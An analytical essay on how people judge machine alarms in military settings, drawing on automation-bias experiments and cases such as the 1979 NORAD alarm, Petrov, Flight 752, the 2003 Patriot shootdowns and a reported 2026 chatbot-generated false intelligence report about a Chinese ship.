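Most experiments on military judgement test whether a person accepts one piece of advice about one target, which is narrower than testing a habit. Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest, with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the overconfidence of beginners. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the survey's knowledge questions about AI correctly, so the results for the most experienced group describe people who have used AI or heard a lot about it more than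 people who understand it.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They practised five times, then judged ten aircraft under time limits of 10 or 7 seconds. After most answers they received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing tests. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

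To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI suggestion in 3.9 per cent of these rounds (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592), counting rounds with correct advice in the totals. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI.

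The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 44 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45 per cent of the public's, and concludes that aversion was far more common than bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the study counts anyone who received correct advice and did not switch as averse. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 524 rounds would be expected, close to the 516 in the count. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer, so cadets who were already right and had no reason to switch would be recorded as averse to algorithms.

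The difference in automation bias is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the difference remains after adjusting for practice scores. However, the cadets had also chosen a military career, and they took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues think training helped but say they cannot prove it.

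They also give the cadets credit for switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and for switching about as often whether it was a person or a machine. The description carried no information in this experiment, because the advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others, though the same behaviour would be good judgement in ordinary life. The result may not distinguish cadets who would check a supplier's claim before believing it from those who would simply believe it.

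Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. They tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the destruction from a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One picture then returned without its symbol, and participants had to say which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could keep or change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

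When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases and the online participants in 67 per cent. The students' accuracy fell from 72 per cent in their initial answers to 54 per cent in their final ones. The online participants' accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing at random. It made little difference whether the robot stood in the room or looked human.

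Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust because the robot had warned that it could make mistakes. But the participants had no practical way to learn how bad its advice was, because nobody told them which answers were right. A robot as accurate as the students would have agreed with them in about 7 of the 12 rounds, and the random one agreed in 6. The experiment shows how readily people accept advice of unknown quality. A new operator is in the same position when nobody has measured how well a system performs in the field.

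The main evidence in the other direction comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, but it does not give the size of the effect. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias.

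This is the best evidence so far about serving personnel, and it counts against the common assumption that they will approve whatever the software proposes. It is less informative about false alarms. An officer who prefers a human source to a machine shows aversion in the strict sense only if the machine is at least as accurate. A lower approval rate also does not show that officers would pick out the false targets, because they might approve fewer strikes on true and false targets alike.

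### Why the results disagree

The aircraft and drone experiments differ most in what participants could check. In the easy rounds that Kahn and colleagues analysed, participants could see the wing and tail and had a guide. In the drone experiment, the symbol had vanished, and participants had only their memory of seeing it for two thirds of a second. Holbrook's students who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, while those who changed their answers had rated theirs at 49.

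The two sets of results are easier to compare after a rough correction, which assumes that participants in the aircraft test first answered about as accurately as they had in practice. On that assumption, the cadets accepted about 10 per cent of the wrong suggestions that contradicted them, and the public accepted about 35 per cent. Holbrook's participants accepted about 60 per cent or more of the suggestions that contradicted them, but some of those suggestions were correct. At the naval base, an operator who can open the underlying echoes is in a position closer to the cadets', while the commander who hears "inbound missile, two minutes" has nothing to inspect and is closer to Holbrook's participants.

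Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing advice only on request, because similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But most of their participants deferred to the machine even after giving an answer and a confidence rating, so making a judgement first was not enough protection. In real use, the alarm usually comes first, often for an object nobody had noticed, so the operator has no earlier opinion to defend. Experiments in which people answer first may therefore understate how often people believe false alarms.

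Shereshevsky attributes aversion to high stakes, arguing that legal scholars have overlooked evidence that people are reluctant to rely on machines when a lot depends on the decision. Yet Holbrook's participants deferred to the machine most of the time, even though the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In both studies, however, people were more cautious about harming civilians. Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", and the Israeli personnel were warier of the machine when more civilians would be harmed. Their apparent attitudes to algorithms may therefore partly reflect reluctance to kill. That reluctance would give some protection against strikes on wrongly listed targets, but it would do less to protect an airliner approaching a warship, because the warship's crew may believe that holding fire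 will kill them.

Explanations closed the gap between human and machine sources in the Israeli experiments and, according to the abstract, led people to evaluate more thoughtfully. But explanations could also make a false alarm more convincing. If a system lists three reasons for calling a building a command post, all drawn from the same outdated record, an officer who reads the list has no more evidence than before. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. An explanation is most useful when it points to something the operator can check elsewhere, such as the date of the last photograph.

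Time pressure probably matters, but these experiments do not isolate its effect. Kahn and colleagues made some rounds harder by combining time limits with hidden features, then excluded those rounds from their analysis of bias. More time is of little use to people who have nothing further to examine, and Holbrook's participants deferred even though they could think for as long as they liked after the last picture appeared.

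Training can reduce bias, as the West Point result suggests, or create it, as when Patriot crews learned to trust the software. A third response, besides bias and aversion, is to ignore the tool. In realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force, the Australian Army Research Centre found that people working with an AI tool may not consider its data at all. Operators who ignore the tool will not be misled by its false alarms, but they will also miss its true ones.

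Testimony from the war in Gaza seems to contradict the Israeli experiments. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) relays interviews by +972 Magazine and Local Call with intelligence officers who had used Lavender, an AI system that reportedly marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing but a stamp of approval. The sources said an internal assessment had found about one identification in ten to be wrong, which would mean about 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 names. Israel disputes this account, saying that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that a person's inclusion does not by itself make an attack lawful.

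Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting, think the claim that officers had only seconds to review each target was probably wrong, and that the way the army used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, the same people could be wary of a machine in an experiment and approve its targets quickly at work. When an officer follows an order to approve every name above a certain score, the error is in the order, and the officer is not necessarily showing automation bias. An experiment that tests one person at a time, with no superior and no quota, will not detect that error.

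### After months with the same system

In all these experiments, people dealt only briefly with an unfamiliar adviser. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying a long working relationship. It reports a field study in which 62 American cadets spent three months in a simulated command post. Forty-one worked with a robot assistant and 21 with a human assistant who did the same jobs, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. At the end, the cadets faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a war. The assistant first advised them to minimise total deaths, then to minimise civilian deaths.

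After the first piece of advice, 30 of the 62 cadets shifted, and 28 of those 30 shifted again after the second. The robot was about as persuasive as the human. Of the 41 cadets the robot advised, 20 shifted after the first advice, compared with 10 of the 21 advised by the human. Yet several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. Operators' stated trust in a machine may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them. The study cannot show what effect the three months had, because every cadet had completed them before the first measurement. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so the study did not test whether people believe false alarms or dismiss true ones.

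Working with a faulty AI system for a long time may affect operators' judgement even after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making the same kind of error when they worked without it. They also applied the bias to ambiguous images. This differs from losing manual skill, because these people had learned a wrong rule. After a force corrects a faulty recogniser, its operators might still see missile launchers where the old version used to mark them.

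None of these studies followed officers who had relied on one working system for months, on a watch where real threats were rare and where they sometimes learned which alarms had been false. Under those conditions, the cry-wolf effect and complacency would both have had time to develop, and it is hard to predict which would be stronger. Half of all cases in the mine and drone experiments were hostile, whereas an officer on a quiet coast may see nothing hostile in a whole tour of duty. The West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no suggestion had no chance to change their answers. It therefore could not show whether officers stop scanning unmarked tracks because the system has been quiet.

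### What people do without a false alarm

False alarms count against a system only if people would do better without the system. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system was older automation, not AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

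The paper gives the case one sentence and cites an earlier paper rather than the official inquiry, so the word "identified" may be too strong. A combat system can record an aircraft's height and course correctly without labelling it an airliner. Overruling a correct label would be something like algorithm aversion, but misreading correct data is a more ordinary mistake. In either case, the error was human and not a false alarm from the system.

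We can't calculate error rates from one disaster involving a crew without AI, or from the Patriot shootdowns, which involved automated batteries. The mine experiment directly compared people working with and without a system, though only students. After some practice, Knocton's participants were right 84 per cent of the time on their own. With a system that was right 83 per cent of the time, they scored 81 per cent at its lower false-alarm rate and 82 per cent at the higher one. At the higher rate, they were also significantly worse at telling mines from harmless objects than when they worked alone.

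## How an alarm is passed upward and checked

An operator who believes an alarm usually reports it to superiors. They can ask for information the operator lacks, such as another radar's picture or an airline's flight plan, but the report often sounds more certain by the time it reaches them.

### How a report gains authority

At the naval base, the operator tells the watch officer, "Possible cruise missile, but it's slow." The watch officer tells the commander, "Inbound missile, two minutes," and the commander tells fleet headquarters that the base is under attack. Each of them is honest but brief, so headquarters does not know that the object is slow, that only one radar has detected it, or that the word "missile" came from a program.

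Uncertainty drops out of written intelligence in a similar way, because a conclusion often rests on a series of inferences. Suppose an analyst reads a ship's cargo list and thinks it 80 per cent likely that one entry refers to a certain kind of metal tube. If it does, the analyst thinks it 80 per cent likely that the tube is of a grade used in nuclear work and, if so, 80 per cent likely that the buyer wants it for weapons. The sentence "the ship is carrying parts for nuclear weapons" depends on all three inferences, and the chance that they are all right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

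The original source of an alarm can also be lost as reports move upward. If two headquarters repeat the same report in their daily summaries, an officer who reads both may think that two separate sources agree. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting.

The format of a report also affects how much people believe it. Officers learn from experience that somebody has usually reviewed a document with the proper headings and reference numbers. A language model can produce the headings in seconds without any review. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, sees a related danger at the top of government, where AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis".

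Preparations often begin before anyone has finished checking the alarm, and other people may mistake them for evidence that the threat is real. An officer at another base who sees aircraft take off may assume that somebody has confirmed the threat.

### The Chinese ship

Most of this seems to have happened in the spring of 2026, in a case that did involve AI. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

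According to CNN's sources, as summarized by Ynetnews, an analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

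Of the four people who told CNN about the preparations, two said armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship and two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked at the report more closely, found that the analyst had used AI, and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

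CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not say where the ship was bound. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference may matter little, because Hindustan Times reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

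Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, also points out two important gaps: exactly how the analyst used AI, and how officials discovered the mistake. If a rule required a final check, the safeguards worked, though very late, but the military was lucky if an officer merely happened to ask where the claim came from.

Everything public about the incident comes from CNN's sources. The other outlets repeat CNN's report and do not independently corroborate it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage, a plausible detail that the other accounts do not include. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and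 remains committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". Officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for how staff should verify AI output before using it in operations.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, refers to intelligence disseminated by the Pacific command. According to CNN, that command supplied the underlying intelligence, but an analyst at Special Operations Command wrote and circulated the false report. Investigators would need to establish which command circulated the report to know whose reviewers should have caught the error.

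Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, if the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it. But it does not explain why the commanders trusted what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, since they apparently did not know that a machine had identified the cargo. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, says that bad intelligence officers have always left out their uncertainty and failed to question their sources. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

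### What a second check is worth

In the earlier example of 10,000 tracks, the system raised on average 9.9 true alarms and 99.9 false ones, so about 9 per cent of its alarms were true. Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates now examines every object that set off an alarm. If its errors are independent of the first system's, it will confirm 99 per cent of the true alarms, or 9.8, and 1 per cent of the false ones, or 1.0. The probability that a confirmed alarm is true is then

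9.8 / (9.8 + 1.0) = 91 per cent

The captain in the earlier example needs a probability of 75 per cent before firing, or 86 per cent if the interceptor is unreliable. One alarm leaves the probability far below both thresholds, but two independent alarms raise it above both.

The result depends almost entirely on whether the second check is independent of the first. A second program that uses the same radar, or was trained on the same examples, will tend to mistake the same light aircraft for missiles. The table shows what happens if the second check still confirms 99 per cent of true alarms but repeats more of the false ones.

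| Share of false alarms that the second check repeats | True alarms confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Probability of a real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% |
| 10% | 9.8 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 50% | 9.8 | 50.0 | 16% |
| 80% | 9.8 | 79.9 | 11% |
| 100% | 9.8 | 99.9 | 9% |

A check that repeats 80 per cent of the false alarms raises the probability that an alarm is real only from 9 to 11 per cent. Even if the check repeats only 10 per cent of them, an alarm it confirms still has an even chance of being false. A commander who hears "two systems confirm it" cannot tell from that which row of the table applies.

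Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If the check that repeats 80 per cent of false alarms fails to confirm an alarm, the probability of a real threat drops from 9 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, because the check would have confirmed nearly every real threat. A commander should therefore take a colleague's objection seriously even if it is based on the same data, but give that colleague's agreement little weight.

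A force that acts only when both sensors agree will also miss more real threats. In the example, the hit rate falls only from 99 to 98 per cent. But the naval base's software detects 70 per cent of missiles at its stricter threshold, and two independent systems of that quality would both detect only 49 per cent. It makes sense for the base to require a second check before firing but not before closing the watertight doors.

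Officials sometimes assume that a second organisation is an independent source. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* relays a warning that American intelligence agencies will probably rely on the same AI models, built from overlapping data, so many of their assessments may agree without being independent. In the case of the Chinese ship, using AI again to format the report did not check the chatbot's answer. A second analyst who gave the same manifest to the same chatbot might well have received the same answer. A photograph of the cargo, the port's records or a specialist's reading of the manifest would have been a better check.

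### Missile warning conferences

American missile warning officers had to check alarms long before AI. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described the procedure in a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 1980. When a sensor detected a possible threat, duty officers at several command posts discussed it by telephone in a missile display conference. If they could not rule out a threat, they convened a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers and could lead to precautions such as preparing bombers for take-off. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president.

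In the 18 months to June 1980, the officers held 3,703 routine conferences on missile activity, 147 missile display conferences about possible threats, and four threat assessment conferences, but no missile attack conferences. Without the lower stages, the president would have had to consider a possible attack about every four days and might well have stopped taking the calls seriously.

The officers also looked for confirmation from both heat-sensing satellites and ground radars, a rule that specialists call dual phenomenology. The satellites can detect a rocket soon after launch, but the radars can detect it only once it rises above the horizon, several minutes later. The two kinds of sensor rarely give a false alarm at the same time, because sunlight on cloud can trigger a heat sensor without producing a radar echo, and birds or space debris may produce an echo without the heat of a launch.

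This protection failed to prevent a serious alarm on 9 November 1979, when screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD), the Pentagon and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Congressional auditors at the General Accounting Office later explained that simulated attack data had got into the live warning system. The data looked convincing because it was designed to resemble an attack. The cause was human error and older automation, not AI.

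Officers convened a threat assessment conference. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president on board. Meanwhile, officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none had detected anything, and the alarm was over within minutes.

In 1979, the screens at the different command posts agreed, but this didn't confirm the alarm because NORAD's computers supplied them all. Officers had to check the sensors directly. Aircraft were in the air before they finished checking, as in the case of the Chinese ship. But the officers in 1979 had a procedure for checking and knew which stations to call. Nobody has reported a similar procedure for tracing an intelligence report back to a chatbot.

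Confirmation cannot settle what a rocket is for, however. The one launched from Norway in 1995 was real but carried scientific instruments.

### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The system was older automation, not AI. Petrov had to tell his superiors what the reports meant.

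Petrov told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he contacted his superiors and said the alarm was false, whereas Keating writes that he decided not to alert them. The difference matters because an officer who says nothing gives his superiors no chance to check. The public story rests mostly on Petrov's interviews and the recollections of Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded Soviet missile defences, rather than on published Soviet records.

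Petrov later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that he distrusted the new satellite system. Both were sound reasons, given his limited evidence. If only one real attack in 20 would begin with so few missiles, while nearly every false alarm would show only a few, then seeing just five would cut the odds of a real attack to about a twentieth of what they had been. And a new system has no record from which to estimate its false-alarm rate.

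Ground radars detected no missiles, but in the first minutes this was weak evidence, because missiles launched from the United States would still have been below the radars' horizon. The lack of detections became strong evidence only later, when real missiles would have come into view. Petrov said he had been far from certain and had put the chances that the alarm was real at about even. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected from clouds.

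Petrov, who is often cited as proof that a human should stay in the decision chain, told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and that he doubted his colleagues would have made the same decision. If he was right, the outcome depended on who was on duty. A better procedure would let any officer report the alarm together with any doubts about it, and tell superiors when the radars should be able to confirm or rule out an attack.

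### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences were waiting for a response. The unit used an older surface-to-air missile system, and the known causes are human errors, not AI. The operator decided that the aircraft was a threat, so this was not strictly a false alarm from the system.

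Iran's investigators found that the crew had failed to align the unit correctly with north. The error was 107 degrees in their first account and 105 in their final report, enough to make an airliner climbing away from the airport appear to come from another direction. The operator detected the aircraft at 02:43:56 UTC and tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The operator fired 45 seconds later, at 02:44:41, "without receiving any response", according to the Iranian account quoted by OPSGROUP.

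Under Iran's procedures, an operator who could not reach the centre and had received no order to fire had to hold fire. The operator fired anyway, then launched a second missile after seeing that the first had not destroyed the aircraft, so the unit missed another chance to stop and check.

Canada lost many citizens and residents on the flight and examined the case in *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021). Its forensic team confirmed from Iran's reports that the operator had to verify targets and obtain approval, but could not identify the coordination centre or its place in the chain of command. Iran's claim that the operator tried and failed to reach the centre therefore remains unconfirmed. The team found no evidence of jamming and thought that, if communications did fail, overloaded command links or overworked staff might have been responsible.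 It also criticised Iran's final report for examining only the operator when it looked for military failings.

There is good reason to examine the levels of command above the operator. Nine other flights had left the same airport, and the Canadian team thought it very likely that the operator had discussed earlier departures with superiors. Those aircraft would also have seemed to come from the wrong direction, so somebody should have had a chance to notice the misalignment. According to Iran's *Factual Report*, the air-defence coordination centre had cleared Flight 752 about 20 minutes before the operator fired. Another Iranian centre had civilian radar data and the flight's details, but the Canadian team found nothing in Iran's reports showing whether the missile unit received this information.

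Any procedure for passing an alarm upward must therefore specify what the unit does if nobody answers. Iran's rule was to hold fire, which was right for a unit beside a busy international airport, where almost everything taking off was harmless. But nothing physically prevented the operator from firing. Engineers could require a code from headquarters before a missile will launch, as nuclear forces do, though an enemy who cut the unit's communications would then also disarm it. A force might accept that risk near an open airport but not on a battlefield. If it cannot accept the risk near an airport, it should close the airspace.

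### What a report should carry upward

A commander can judge an alarm properly only if the report includes what the people lower down knew. At the naval base, the operator could say: "Possible cruise missile, one radar. Software label, score 87. Slow for a missile. No second sensor yet. The harbour tower should see it in thirty seconds." This takes about ten seconds to say, so there is time for it even when the commander has only two minutes.

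An alarm report should begin by naming the sensor or document on which its claim rests. Anyone who repeats the report should cite that source, so that readers do not count it twice. In the case of the Chinese ship, the source was intelligence about a manifest, and a commander who knew that could have asked a specialist to read it.

The alarm report should also state what AI did. A label that reads only "AI used" will soon mean very little, because the Pentagon wants about three million people to have the technology, and many of them will use it to correct their grammar. Readers need to know whether a model edited the text or supplied the conclusion. Even a precise label may lead some officers to dismiss true warnings, since the Israeli experiments found that officers were less willing to approve strikes on information from a machine. Telling them how often the system has been right in similar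 conditions would help more than the label alone.

A report of an alarm should give the software's score, explain the level of confidence, and include the predictive value under current conditions if anybody knows it. It should also record any disagreement. Head Topics describes a thought experiment about the 2011 meeting at which President Obama's advisers gave different estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. An AI system might have merged their views into a single figure of 63.7 per cent, which would have looked more precise but hidden why they disagreed.

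The report should then list what people have checked and what they have not, including whether a second check used the same data or software as the first. This list shows readers where an error could still be. It is more practical than the three senators' call for standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", because no standard can guarantee that, just as none could rule out human errors.

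Finally, the author should name evidence that could disprove the report and say when it could be available. At the naval base, this is the view from the harbour tower. For Petrov, it was the radar picture a few minutes later, and for the Chinese ship, it might have been an engineer's description of the listed part. If the author cannot name any such evidence, the commander should treat the claim as unconfirmed, even if the document looks official.

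## How an action already under way is stopped

By the time a commander learns that an alarm is doubtful, aircraft, ships or missiles may already be on their way. Whether anyone can still stop them depends mainly on how far the action has gone and who has the authority to call it off.

### Forms of override

| Override | Who can do it | Until when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding approval | The operator or commander whose consent the system needs | The moment of launch | The weapon does not fire |
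| Vetoing an automatic action | Usually the operator at the console | The end of the system's countdown | The weapon fires |
| Recalling forces | The commander who sent them, or a superior | The first shot or boarding, if they can still receive orders | The forces carry on |
| Aborting a weapon in flight | The crew that launched it, if the weapon accepts commands | Shortly before impact | The weapon continues towards its target |
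| Switching to a more restrictive mode | The crew, or the commander who controls fire over the whole area | Any time, though it may not affect a weapon already launched | The system stays in its current mode |

*The Human Side of Automation*, an Army Research Laboratory report (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which operator approval and operator veto are adjacent steps. At step five the computer acts if the operator approves, and at step six it acts unless the operator objects within a limited time.

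Recalling forces depends on communications, because a patrol boat that has lost radio contact will carry out its last order. A commander can avoid this by telling the crew in advance to turn back at a set point unless they receive a further order. The US Strategic Air Command adopted this rule for its nuclear bombers in the late 1950s. A false warning could then send the bombers towards the Soviet Union, but they needed a further order to continue to their targets.

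Some weapons accept commands after launch. A Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight, but nobody can stop rounds that a Phalanx gun has already fired. In American air defence, "hold fire" means that crews must launch nothing more at the target and must also stop missiles already in the air if they can. "Cease fire" means that they launch nothing more but let those missiles continue, so an officer who gives that order in a hurry may not save the aircraft.

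The person who can give the order to stop firing may belong to another service. According to the U.S. Army's 2020 air-defence manual, *FM 3-01*, Army officers command the Army's missile batteries, but an area air defence commander for the whole joint force controls their fire. Commanders may delegate the authority to engage, and in an intense air battle they may delegate it even to the leaders of small teams with short-range Avenger missiles. U.S. Air Force doctrine also allows commanders to delegate the authority to issue fire control orders. Delegation makes both shooting and stopping faster, but a commander who wants everyone to stop has to reach every team.

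### How much time there is

Suppose the software at the naval base recommends firing 15 seconds after the radar first detects an object. An interceptor must leave by second 60 to reach a real missile in time, and it takes 30 seconds to contact higher command and get an answer. The time left for the operator to work out what the object is comes to

60 − 15 − 30 = 15 seconds

The operator must therefore make the call by second 30. An operator who spends 20 seconds on the radar echoes instead of 15 will get an answer at second 65, when it is too late to fire. If four alarms arrive together, the operator has less than four seconds for each.

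The crew can gain time if one person calls higher command at second 15 while another keeps checking. The checks can then go on for 45 seconds, but higher command will at first hear of an alarm that nobody has examined. The commander could also let the operator decide alone, which leaves the same 45 seconds for checks but loses whatever higher command knows about flight plans and other radars.

An abort control gives the crew more time to decide. If the interceptor flies for 30 seconds and accepts commands until 5 seconds before impact, a crew that fires at second 60 can change its mind until second 85. The extra 25 seconds help if new evidence arrives, such as a report from the harbour tower. But if the crew aborts and the threat was real, there will be no time for another shot.

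A boarding operation allows more time for checks. Suppose a team needs six hours to reach a ship. If it takes two hours to trace the intelligence report to its author and one hour to reach the commander, three hours remain for a specialist to read the cargo manifest. Officials stopped the Chinese ship operation only shortly before the planned boarding. When hours are available, having nobody assigned to question the report is a greater danger than running out of time. Planners can require a fresh approval before the aircraft take off and another before anyone boards, so that the operation stops if either is missing.

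### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews in Iraq had seconds or minutes to act. The Patriot used older automation, not AI. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it, and the crew can do little else to influence the engagement.

Engineers had adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more crowded and ambiguous. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, official guidance was not to use the automatic mode. In 1991, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley, a psychologist who had studied the Patriot since the late 1970s, warned against this reliance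 in 1992, without effect. The Army later reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew queried it using identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic system to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and got no answer. They fired and killed both airmen.

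The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had, and were so broad that an ordinary descent met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

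The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had withheld approval for longer, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which might have saved the aircraft. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given little attention to recognising false alarms.

Accounts of the timing differ. FlightGlobal also gives less than a minute, and adds that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time for a decision at under ten seconds. The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, an Australian Army article, gives three minutes from classification to the destruction of the aircraft. Some of these writers may have timed from different events. The British figure is probably the most reliable, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data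 recorder and statements from both countries' personnel. The difference affects how one judges the crew, who could hardly have consulted anyone in ten seconds but might have asked the neighbouring battery if they had a minute.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but thought the rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

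After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired an interceptor, whose seeker found a Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

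An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military investigation also faulted operators at two batteries. Hawley considers the reprimand unfair and a product of hindsight. The objection is persuasive, because a crew will abort only if somebody doubts the target after launch, and this crew apparently still believed it had fired at a ballistic missile. The commanders' precaution also meant that an ordinary order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire.

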